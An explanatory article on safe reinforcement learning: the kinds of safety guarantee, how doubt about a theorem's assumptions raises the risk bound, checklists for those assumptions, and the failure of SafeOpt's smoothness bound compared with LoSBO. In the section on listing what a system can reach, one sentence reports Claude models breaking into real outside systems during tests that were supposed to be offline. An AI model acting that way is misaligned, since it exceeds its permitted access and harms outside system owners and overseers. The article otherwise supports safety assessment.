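# Safety guarantees in reinforcement learning when their assumptions fail, and what can take their place

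## What a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used it to make robots walk, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. Trial and error is a poor way to learn when an error can injure someone or wreck the machine. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least the 1990s, in a field called safe reinforcement learning.

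A safety guarantee is a proved statement that, if certain assumptions are true, harm is impossible or its probability or expected amount stays below a stated figure. The assumptions matter as much as the figure. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that such guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement.

### A drone and its model

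The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, the state includes the drone's position, speed and battery charge, and the wind. An action might be a change of heading. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state. For example, a gust may carry the drone a metre further than its motors would. The reward might be 10 points for a delivered parcel, minus a point for each minute of flight. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the model is wrong if a hard landing yesterday cracked a rotor arm and the state does not include cracks.

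A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, and learning is the search for a policy with a high expected total reward. At the start the agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. One flight from take-off to landing is an episode. Training is the period in which the policy still changes, and deployment is the period of use that follows. A drone that trains over a city rather than in a simulator can put people at risk while it explores.

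So far nothing keeps the drone away from walls. The designer could subtract points for coming too close, but enough quick deliveries may outweigh the penalty. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) tried penalties on a humanoid robot that was learning to squat. A well-chosen penalty did about as well as their own method, but the right size depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to find it in advance.

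Guarantees start from a safety specification, a formal statement of what counts as unsafe that is separate from the reward. It may be a set of forbidden states, such as all positions within a metre of a building. It may also be a limit on a cost, a number the designer defines in addition to the reward. The cost could be one unit for every time step in the forbidden zone.

### Four kinds of promise

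*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint. Four kinds of promise are enough for judging how useful a guarantee is in practice. Three are limits on harm, and the fourth is a comparison. In the table, U is the set of unsafe states, s and a are the state and action at step t, c is the cost, d is its limit, V is the expected total reward of a policy, and ζ is a small allowance.

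| Promise | For the drone | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Never unsafe | It never comes within a metre of a building | s(t) is outside U at every step |
| Unsafe with at most a stated probability | It comes that close on at most 1% of flights | P(s(t) is in U at some step) ≤ δ |
| Expected cost below a limit | It spends, on average, at most one time step per flight that close | E[sum of c(s(t), a(t))] ≤ d |
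| No worse than a baseline policy | The new policy earns about as much as the present one, or more | V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ |

Guaranteeing that the drone is never unsafe usually requires checking each action before the drone takes it. A shield is a component that does this with a model of the environment and blocks actions it computes to be unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "provably safe" for methods that give this guarantee in both training and operation. These methods require a model that covers everything safety-relevant the real system can do. Engineers also often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count collisions that somebody else made unavoidable. Wachi and colleagues list two algorithms, Sauté RL and Simmer, that keep the total cost under its limit with probability one,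 but only after learning has converged.

A probabilistic guarantee must specify the period its probability covers. Brunke and colleagues define probabilistic safety as the chance that a constraint holds at a given time step, whereas Wachi and colleagues apply the limit to the whole episode. A drone that decides 100 times a second makes 1,000 decisions in a ten-second flight. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of a violation, only about one flight in 23,000 would have none. If the chance were instead 1% for the whole flight, a hundred independent flights would still have a 63% chance of at least one violation.

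This kind of guarantee can cover training as well as deployment, and all four methods with such a guarantee in Wachi and colleagues' table cover both. Sometimes the protection during training depends on the initial policy. In Mestres and colleagues' theorem, if the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy stays within a margin of the limit. If it is unsafe, the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit shrinks towards that margin over time, and the drone flies with the larger excess until then.

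Limits on expected cost are among the most popular constraints, largely because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward. They are easy to misread because they limit only the average over runs. Suppose the limit is an average of one time step per flight in the forbidden zone. A policy that spends one step there on every flight meets the limit, and so does a policy that stays out for 99 flights and spends 100 steps there on the hundredth. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) notes that a small expected cost can leave a non-negligible probability of an unsafe run.

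A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of a violation. The chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violating steps, so holding that number to 0.01 also holds the chance to 1%. Mestres and colleagues used this approach in their experiments because training on the probability directly tended to stall. The limit on expected cost is stricter than the limit on probability. For example, a 1% chance of 100 violating steps meets the 1% limit on probability, but the expected number of violating steps is 1, a hundred times the limit of 0.01. The bound on probability also weakens if the algorithm discounts later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ to the power t for some γ below 1. By Mestres and colleagues' formula, over 1,000 steps, γ = 0.999 turns a 1% limit into about 1.7%, and γ = 0.99 leaves no usable limit.

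Many of the best-known algorithms for expected cost have no proof of safety at any stage. Among those that learn by interacting with the environment, Wachi and colleagues credit only one, DOPE, with a proof that covers training; the other proofs apply only after the algorithm has converged. More recently, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, their method keeps the expected cost under its limit in every training episode. That limit applies to the average cost over the possible flights of that episode's policy, so the actual flight may still exceed it.

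A guarantee that compares a new policy with a baseline sets no absolute standard of safety. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) compute a new policy from records of an old one and guarantee that, with probability above 1 − δ, the new policy's expected total reward is at most ζ below the old one's. The guarantee applies to deployment, and training doesn't need one because the agent learns from the records without flying. Because the comparison is based on reward, a crash matters only as much as the reward counts it, and if the old policy hits a chimney once a month, the new one may do so too.

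*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the comparison to training and requires that the learner never perform significantly worse than the baseline. It is impossible to guarantee that the learner never does worse at all, because once the drone has tried something new, it may be in a state that the baseline policy would never have reached and from which even that policy does badly.

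### What doubt about the assumptions does to the figure

Each of these promises has the form "if A, then safe", where A is all the assumptions together. The theorem of Vignola and colleagues assumes, among other things, that random disturbances are Gaussian, that a prior model of the drone's dynamics is wrong by no more than a known amount, and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under all the dynamics that model allows. If any of these assumptions is false, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees that the drone is safe.

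Published experiments can fall short of the conditions their theorems require. Mestres and colleagues flew a small Crazyflie drone in an arena, where it avoided obstacles, including two that approached it. They state that the experiments did not meet some conditions of their theorems, including the required number of trial runs per update and the limit on the size of each update. The evidence for that drone's safety is therefore its performance in simulation and in the air. The theorems may explain why the method was worth trying, but their figures do not apply to these experiments.

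Where A is merely doubtful, one can still calculate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, and they begin with the rule of total probability, which for the drone reads:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) · P(A) + P(harm | not A) · P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The guarantee limits P(harm | A) to δ. It sets no limit on P(harm | not A), which, like any probability, is at most 1. Putting both limits into the equation gives:

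P(harm) ≤ δ · P(A) + P(not A)

If a guarantee has δ = 0.01 and an assessor has 10% doubt about A, the bound is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.109, or nearly 11%, compared with 1% from the theorem alone. Reducing δ tenfold to 0.001 lowers the bound only to 0.1009, while halving the doubt and keeping δ at 0.01 lowers it to 0.0595. Even a proof that harm is impossible, with δ = 0, leaves the bound at 0.1 because, as Ord and colleagues observe, "impossible" here means only that the probability is zero given A.

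The same calculation works for expected cost, with the worst possible total cost in place of 1, and the bound can rise by more. Suppose the guarantee limits the expected time in the forbidden zone to one step per flight, and a flight lasts 1,000 steps. A 10% chance that the assumptions are false raises the bound to 1 × 0.9 + 1,000 × 0.1, or 100.9 steps.

The two numbers in the bound describe different kinds of uncertainty. The figure δ covers chance inside the model, such as gusts, sensor noise and which flights happened to end up in the data. If the model is right, one could in principle check δ by counting failures over many repetitions. P(A) is a judgement about the model itself. If the drone's map omits a crane that went up last week, repeating the flight with the same map does not average out the error, because every flight shares it. No theorem supplies P(A), so whoever relies on the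 guarantee has to estimate it from inspection, tests and the record of similar systems.

That estimate can hardly be extremely close to 1. Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers and at errors in simple but serious calculations, such as hospital drug doses. They put the chance that a solid-looking argument has a serious flaw at one in a thousand, which they considered rather optimistic. Proofs in reinforcement learning may do better than medical papers on average, but A also includes the assumption that the software correctly implements the algorithm in the theorem. A δ of one in a billion gives little assurance when the doubts about A are that large.

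The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since it treats harm as certain whenever A is false, and often it is not. If the assessor can defend P(harm | not A) = 0.2, the total falls from 0.109 to 0.009 + 0.02 = 0.029. Ord and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance. The total probability is just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure and a thousandth of the pessimistic bound. A backup controller or an alert human supervisor can reduce P(harm | not A), the probability of harm when the theorem's assumptions have failed.

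### Why some assumption is unavoidable

We cannot shrink A to nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information that distinguishes them.

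Suppose two worlds differ only in which action leads to Heaven. The agent has the same information in both before its first move, so it picks the left-hand action with the same probability p in both. It is ruined with probability p in the world where that action is the ruinous one, and with probability 1 − p in the other, so in at least one world its chance of ruin is at least a half. This is true of any learning rule, and learning from the mistake comes too late because the agent gets only one choice.

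Even keeping the drone on the ground guarantees safety only if someone already knows that the ground is safe, and this knowledge is an assumption too. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) likewise states that without prior knowledge of either a safe set or the dynamics, it is impossible to guarantee safety for even the first step of learning.

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible into three families. The most common is that all errors are recoverable. Theorists may assume that someone periodically resets the agent to its starting point, or that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that good behaviour later makes up for bad behaviour now. This is true of a drone in a simulator but not of a drone over a street. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems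 would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent.

The assumption can also be built into the definition of success. Some theorems measure the agent only against the best it can still achieve from its current situation. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since every action there is as good as any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that where destruction is repeatedly possible, an agent that explores enough to become optimal by this measure in the long run ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

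Another family of assumptions gives the agent prior knowledge. It may know which actions are catastrophic, or have a policy known to be safe, or have a model whose errors stay within a known bound. The drone, for example, could have a surveyed map and a tested flight controller. Vignola and colleagues, whose theorem relies on such knowledge, call safety "generally ill-posed" without it. Some of the work that gives the agent a safe policy also assumes periodic resets.

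The remaining family relies on outside help. The agent can ask a mentor, a person or trusted system, which action to take, and so learn about a fatal action without trying it. Some theorems show how an agent can do this while asking less and less often. They assume a mentor who is competent at avoiding the failures that matter, though not necessarily the best possible pilot, and who is within reach when the drone asks. Plaut and colleagues accept that the Heaven or Hell problem also applies to their own work. They argue that a mentor is often the more natural assumption in high-stakes uses, where resets and reversibility may be missing.

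## Listing the assumptions a guarantee depends on

To estimate P(A), the probability that a guarantee's assumptions are all true, an assessor first needs to list them. Papers seldom state them all in one place. Some appear under the heading "Assumption", while others are in the definition of the environment, the inputs to the algorithm, a footnote or a step of the proof.

### Taking a theorem apart

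Four steps turn a theorem into a list that an engineer can work through:

1. Find each condition. Besides the numbered assumptions, read the problem definition, the algorithm's inputs and the proof, then compare the theorem with the code used in the experiments.
2. Name the quantity that the condition fixes, such as a top wind speed, a set of states or the cost of a policy.
3. Ask who could know that quantity. It may be the manufacturer, the operator, a domain expert or nobody.
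4. Mark whether someone can check the condition before use, during use or never.

"Never" means that no amount of testing could establish the condition, though a single observation may refute it. If a theorem assumes that the wind stays at or below 12 metres per second, a year of measurements within that limit would not prove the assumption, but one gust of 14 would refute it.

*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) offers good practice in listing assumptions. The paper's safeguard learns a model of a robot's motion from data collected in advance, with an error margin for each prediction. It then replaces any action that fails its safety test with a nearby one that passes. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state has an action that passes.

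The only condition labeled "Assumption" requires that in every state some control can increase the speed at which the robot moves away from the hazard. For a drone, this means knowing the weakest braking available anywhere in its operating range, which the manufacturer could calculate from thrust and weight. Zhao and colleagues note that one can obtain a lower bound by sampling states and controls. Samples alone may miss the worst state, such as a steep descent on a low battery, unless something limits how much the braking can change between sampled points.

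The problem definition contains at least four more conditions: the motion is deterministic, a small change in state or control has a limited effect on the next state, the measurements have no noise, and the user has specified the safe set correctly. The manufacturer of the drone's sensors already knows that their measurements are noisy. Zhao and colleagues suggest reducing the noise, but the assessor still has to find out how much remains.

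### The classes of assumption

Most assumptions fall into a few classes. Assumptions about dynamics and disturbances limit how the system moves and how strongly its surroundings can disturb it, for example by requiring that gusts never exceed a stated speed. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues assume that transition probabilities do not change over time, and they note that complete safety generally cannot be guaranteed if disturbances are unbounded, as with Gaussian noise. For a shield, the main question is how much its model differs from the real environment.

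Many safety proofs assume that every state has a safe action. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so at 10 metres from a wall it may have no safe action left. Krasowski and colleagues use a weaker condition, requiring only that the system start in a state with at least one verified safe action. An action counts as verified only if every state it can lead to also has a verified safe action. The safety of each step then follows from the step before, but someone still has to verify that the first state has such an action.

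Assuming a known safe starting policy is stronger than assuming that a safe policy exists, because the learner must have the policy before it begins. The manufacturer's tested flight controller would be one such policy.

Smoothness means that similar situations have similar results. Theorems often express it with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change, or with a bound on a function's norm, which is harder to interpret. The airflow around a drone may change gradually as the drone nears the ground, but the drone's speed changes abruptly when it touches down.

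Full observation means that the agent's measurements include everything relevant to safety. A household robot lacks this if a cat walks behind a sofa, out of the camera's view. Representative data come from the conditions in which the system will work, so records of summer flights do not represent flights in icing conditions. Guarantees estimated from data also depend on assumptions about how the data were sampled, such as independence between flights.

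A specification is correct only if it includes every harm that matters. If a drone's forbidden zone covers buildings but not power lines, the drone can hit a power line and still satisfy the specification. Domain experts can find omissions, but nobody can prove that none remain.

Exact optimization means the algorithm finds the best solution to its training problem. For some problems, a solver can get as close to that solution as the user wants and report the remaining error. Training a neural network usually gives no measure of this error.

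Finally, many proofs assume that the system carries out each command in full and on time. A drone that makes 100 decisions a second has ten milliseconds for each one, including the safety check. Krasowski and colleagues write that a failsafe controller is the only feasible option when computing all the safe actions takes too long.

An engineer should also list what the system can reach, since a model of the environment usually leaves out anything its designers believe the system can't affect. Anthropic (September 2026) reports in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" that its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration.

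### A safety critic assumed to be exact

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a second neural network, the safety critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a later failure for a given state and action. It learns in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. When the policy moves to a new task, the algorithm rejects any action whose estimated failure probability exceeds a threshold ε. Their theorem states that every policy used during learning on the new task stays within that threshold.

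Srinivasan and colleagues make four numbered assumptions for the analysis "but not in our experiments". The first is that the critic's estimates are exact for every state and action it has experienced. Nobody knows the true values, but a tester can compare predicted failure rates with observed ones and may find that the critic is wrong.

The second is that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with probability above ε. If ε is 5% and a robot has a one in a thousand chance of falling at some step, the assumption is false. The third is that the earlier training data covers the states and actions of the new task. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after training at 0.3, and the faster gait could easily involve states missing from the earlier data.

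The fourth assumption is that every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state. As written, this requires only a probability above zero, so an action that fails 99% of the time would satisfy it. The proof uses a stronger assumption, missing from the numbered list, that every safe state has an action whose failure probability is below the threshold.

The proof also depends on the critic's estimates staying correct when the task changes. The critic is defined using the first environment's transition probabilities, while the theorem concerns the second environment. In one variant, Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction under the robot's feet in the second environment, so even exact estimates for the first could still have been wrong there.

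The code has a fallback for when the fourth assumption fails. The code samples several actions and discards those the critic rates as too risky. If none is left, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk. The theorem does not cover this fallback, but an operator can count how often it is used.

The robot fell about 5% of the time during learning, roughly a third as often as with a standard algorithm. An agent in a simpler navigation task fell about 1% of the time. These rates are too old to indicate what current systems can do. The critic may well have caused the improvement, but the theorem does not give a failure rate for the experiments, because they did not rely on its assumptions.

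### A learned prior assumed to be optimal

*SAFER*, by Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), has a stronger guarantee, that there will be no violations. A simulated robot arm has to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. A model called the prior first learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe. It converts an abstract action z, a list of numbers, into a movement of the arm, and values of z near zero should give the movements that are most likely under the prior. The guarantee is a proposition that there is some limit η such that every z between −η and η gives a safe movement in every state.

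The proof assumes that every state has a safe action. It also assumes that training has found the optimal prior, so that every safe action is much more likely under the prior than every unsafe one. This second assumption already contains most of the result, since the only remaining step is that likely actions have z near zero.

The second assumption cannot be exactly true for a smooth model of continuous movements. As the gripper's path shifts gradually towards the side of the container, the movement eventually becomes unsafe. The movements just before and just after that point are almost identical, so they have almost the same likelihood under the prior. An assessor can therefore mark this assumption as false before running any tests.

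The proposition also leaves η unspecified. Slack and colleagues estimated it from the labelled data and, for their main experiments, chose a range that allowed up to 15% unsafe actions, because a very tight range kept the arm from solving the task. Over 50,000 training steps, the average number of violations ranged from 7 on one task to 1,707 on another. On all six tasks, their method had fewer violations than the four methods they compared it with. Like the safety critic's results, these figures only describe past runs, but they show how a guarantee of zero violations can become a tolerance of 15% in the implementation.

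The prior also needs representative data that include unsafe examples. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that it may learn poorly where nobody has recorded failures or can simulate them.

### A safe policy that the learner must already know

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, first released in 2024, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) work out which guarantees are possible with different amounts of prior knowledge. They measure learning by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best policy that meets the constraints. Sublinear regret means the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

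If the only assumption is that some policy meets the cost limits, an algorithm can keep both regret and total violation sublinear. If some policy meets the limits with a margin, but the learner does not know which, total violation can stay below a constant however long learning continues. To meet the limits in every episode from the start, with high probability, the learner must know a policy that meets them with a margin and know that policy's expected costs.

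The algorithm for this last case chooses at random, before each episode, between the known policy and a newly learned one. Suppose an episode has n steps, each costing at most 1, the limit on expected cost is d, and the known policy's expected cost is b. An untested policy could cost as much as n. If the known policy runs with probability λ, the expected cost is at most λb + (1 − λ)n, which stays within the limit if

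λ ≥ (n − d) / (n − b)

For a drone with 1,000 steps per flight, a limit of one step in the forbidden zone and a known policy that never enters it, λ is 0.999, so at first the drone tries a new policy on only one flight in a thousand. As its estimates improve, the algorithm can use the new policy more often. However, the drone might spend all 1,000 steps of a flight with the new policy in the forbidden zone, because the constraint limits only the expected cost.

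An error in b can break the guarantee. If the known policy spends half a step per flight in the forbidden zone, the expected cost could reach 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 1.5, which is above the limit. An operator who is unsure of b can keep the guarantee by entering a figure that is certainly too high but still below d, although this makes learning slower.

Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that some such knowledge is necessary. *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both be safe with high probability and have sublinear regret. This holds even in very simple problems, where the learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions with random results.

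*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a similar result as follows. Suppose a learner begins with a set of actions it knows to be safe, and even perfect knowledge of those actions would not show that any other action is safe. A learner that must be safe in every round can then never leave the initial set. If the best action in the set is worse by c than the best safe action overall, the learner loses at least c per round. Its regret over T rounds is therefore at least cT, which is not sublinear.

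A known safe policy with a margin removes this obstacle, but the smaller the margin, the larger the unavoidable regret. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) proves that regret must include a term proportional to Δ√T/ρ, where ρ is the safe strategy's margin and Δ is how much worse that strategy performs than the best strategy allowed.

Stradi and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because operators often have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. That is plausible for a parked drone, but not true of a drone in flight or a ventilator keeping a patient alive.

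### Commands and what the machine does with them

A drone moves sideways by tilting, and tilting takes time. Engineers often train a policy on a simplified model in which the drone reaches the commanded tilt at once, and leave the real motion to a low-level controller. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much of a guarantee survives this simplification. If the expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified model is at most δ, the full system stays safe for the whole flight with probability at least

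1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

Here e₀ is the initial gap between commanded and actual tilt, and α is the largest share of that gap that can remain after one step. β limits how much a change of command can add to the gap, and D limits the total change in commands over the flight. L limits how much an error in tilt can change the probabilities of the drone's next position and speed.

For example, if δ = 0.01, e₀ = 0, L = 0.1, β = 0.2, α = 0.8 and D = 1, the guaranteed probability of safety falls from 99% to 89%. If the policy changes its commands ten times as much, so that D = 10, the formula gives a negative number and there is no guarantee. Engineers can estimate α and β in bench tests before training, but D depends on the learned policy. A limit on tilt keeps D finite, but on a long flight D may still be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

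Rabiei and colleagues tested one policy on a simulated drone with low-level controllers of different speed and damping, using 100 starting points for each controller. Unsafe flights occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, where the drone followed commands poorly. This supports the theorem's claim that safety depends on how well the drone follows commands, but the experiment did not meet the theorem's condition on δ. The theorem limits the expected total number of unsafe steps in a flight, whereas the training code applied its limit of 0.025 to a discounted total divided by the number of steps, which is far looser for long flights.

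### Checks and signs of failure

| Assumption | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics and disturbances stay within stated limits | Before use, test at the edges of the operating range; during use, compare predicted and actual motion | A disturbance or prediction error exceeds its limit |
| Every state has a safe action | Before use, calculate stopping distances from the worst states | No action passes the safety test and the fallback runs |
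| The learner has a safe starting policy | Before use, examine its operating record and set an upper limit on its cost | Its measured cost rises above that limit |
| The system is smooth | Before use, derive the constant from physics; tests can only refute it | Two nearby measurements differ by more than the constant allows |
| The agent observes everything relevant | Before use, match each hazard to a sensor that detects it | The same readings and action lead to results the model cannot explain |
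| The data are representative | Before use, compare recorded conditions with planned ones; during use, compare new inputs with the data | Inputs fall outside the recorded range |
| The specification is correct | Never fully; experts can review it for missing hazards | Harm or a near miss occurs while the specification is satisfied |
| Optimization is exact | Before use, obtain the solver's error limit; for a neural network, test predictions on new runs | Failures are more frequent than predicted |
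| Actuators carry out commands in time | Before use, measure delay and tracking error; during use, compare command and response | The tracking error grows or a decision misses its deadline |
| The system is isolated | Before use, try to reach the outside from within; during use, log connections | Any contact with an outside system |

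## Checking smoothness assumptions in safe optimization

Safe Bayesian optimization methods tune a few settings of a machine by experiment, without trying unsafe values. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) list uses including drone controllers, deep brain stimulation and a particle accelerator. The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. Its safety guarantee depends on a smoothness assumption that is very hard to check.

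### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting of a drone's controller, which determines how hard the drone corrects when a gust pushes it off course. After each test flight, the engineer takes the drone's smallest distance from any building and subtracts the metre that the specification requires. The result is the score, and a score of 0 or more is safe. Nobody knows in advance how the score depends on the setting, and each measurement contains some noise. SafeOpt then works as follows:

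1. Start from at least one setting already known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. For every setting, this statistical model gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.
3. Form the interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β is a number that controls the width.
4. Accept a setting as safe only if its lower limit clears the safety threshold. The original version also uses a Lipschitz constant. It takes the lower limit at an accepted setting, subtracts the most that the score could fall on the way to a new setting, and accepts the new one if the result still clears the threshold.
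5. Among the accepted settings, pick out those that might be the best and those that might reveal further safe settings. Try the one with the widest interval, then return to step 2.

If, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true score lies inside the interval for every setting in every round, then with at least that probability SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting. The guarantee therefore holds only if β makes the intervals wide enough.

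### What the norm measures

A Gaussian process needs a kernel, a function k that specifies how closely the scores of two settings should be related. In common kernels, k is 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The functions that can be built from a kernel form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and each function in it has a norm. Roughly, the norm is large if the function takes large values or changes a lot between settings for which k is close to 1.

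Suppose the score is +1 at one setting and −1 at another. Any function in the space that passes through both points has a norm of at least √(2 / (1 − k)), where k is the kernel's value for the two settings. If the settings are far apart, so that k is almost 0, the norm is at least about 1.4. If they are so close that k is 0.99, it is at least about 14.

The norm enters β directly. The formula that Fiedler and colleagues recommend is

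β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ) / δ))

Here B is an upper bound on the norm of the true score function, R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance used to fit the model, I is the identity matrix, and K is the table of kernel values for the settings tested so far. The second term allows for noise and can be computed from the data once R is known, but the first term has to come from a source other than the data.

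Measurements cannot supply an upper bound B on the norm without a further assumption. They can show that the norm is at least a certain size, as the two points above do, but the function may always vary more between the tested settings. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge of a machine into an upper bound, except in trivial cases. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter paper for control engineers, repeats that established engineering knowledge cannot at present bound the norm reliably. An assessor therefore has to conclude that nobody can currently know B.

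Programmers have mostly avoided the problem by setting β to a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that did not use a constant. The guarantee does not apply to such programs. An engineer also cannot find a good constant by trial and error, because the errors would be the crashes that SafeOpt is supposed to prevent.

### What wrong values do

To measure the effect with a known norm, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random test functions, each with a norm of 10. They set each function's safety threshold a little below its average and gave SafeOpt a valid Lipschitz constant. They ran each version 10,000 times on each function, with fresh noise each time and 20 trials per run. For Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for the version that computes β from the formula, they set δ to 0.01, so at most 1% of runs should be unsafe.

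| Version | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

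Final performance is the share of the gap between the safety threshold and the best possible score that the final setting achieved.

With the common shortcut, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe. A norm of 10 requires a β above 10, so the shortcut made the intervals less than a fifth of the required width. With the correct norm, no run on any function was unsafe. With the norm set to 2.5, a quarter of its true value, 1,338 runs on the worst function were unsafe, although the guarantee allows at most 100.

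The average for that version, 0.859%, is below 1%. This doesn't reassure an engineer, because the guarantee applies to each function separately and a drone has only one. An assessor still needs averages like these to estimate P(harm | not A), although results from random functions on a computer may be a poor guide to a particular machine.

A bound on the norm is also valid only for one kernel. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm a kernel with a length scale four times too long, which implies a score that changes much more slowly than the real one did. They report unsafe runs in 12.57% of all cases and in 9.43% of cases for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since an average can't exceed the worst case, but each is far above 1%.

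### Why a very large bound is no cure

An engineer who doesn't know the norm might enter a very large value to be safe, which makes β large. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts a score of 0.9 for an untried setting, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the threshold is 0. With β = 2 the lower limit is 0.78, and with β = 10 it is 0.3, so SafeOpt may try the setting. With β = 20 the lower limit is −0.3, and SafeOpt rejects it. If SafeOpt rejects every setting except the first, it doesn't get the new measurements it needs to narrow the intervals, so it learns nothing more.

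In the experiments, 30% of runs never started exploring even with the correct norm, and doubling the norm raised that share to 68%. An engineer who has no idea whether the norm is nearer 10 or 1,000 also cannot tell whether assuming 100 is cautious.

Users therefore have a strong incentive to choose a small β, and reports of successful use do not show that the guarantee applied. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* concludes that, in practice, SafeOpt and its relatives give "cautious behavior" but do not ensure that a hard safety limit holds.

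### LoSBO: a slope limit and a noise limit

The remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It keeps the Gaussian process for deciding which safe setting is worth trying, but no longer uses it to decide which settings are safe. After measuring a score y at one setting, LoSBO accepts every setting at distance d for which

y − E − L·d ≥ h

where E is the largest possible noise, L is the Lipschitz constant and h is the safety threshold. The proof takes two steps. The true score at the tested setting is at least y − E, and over a distance d it can fall by at most L·d. If both limits are correct and the first setting is safe, LoSBO never tries an unsafe one. This is a certainty and not merely a high probability.

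Suppose the drone's threshold is 0, the measured score is 1.0, the noise is at most 0.1 and the slope is at most 2. The true score is then at least 0.9, so LoSBO accepts all settings within 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 of the tested one. If the true slope is 4, the score at the edge of that range could be 0.9 − 4 × 0.45 = −0.9, and the drone would pass 10 centimetres from a wall instead of a metre. An error in the noise limit can also break the guarantee. If the slope limit is right but the noise can reach 0.3, the score at the edge could be 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

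In the experiments above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs and failed to start in only 0.018% of runs. Its final performance was 90.9%, better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. It could use β = 2 without risk because β now affects only which safe setting it chooses. But Fiedler and colleagues had found the slope limit by evaluating each test function on a fine grid and adding 10%. Engineers can't do this with a real drone because many of the grid points would be unsafe. The results agree with the proof, but they don't show that engineers can find a correct limit.

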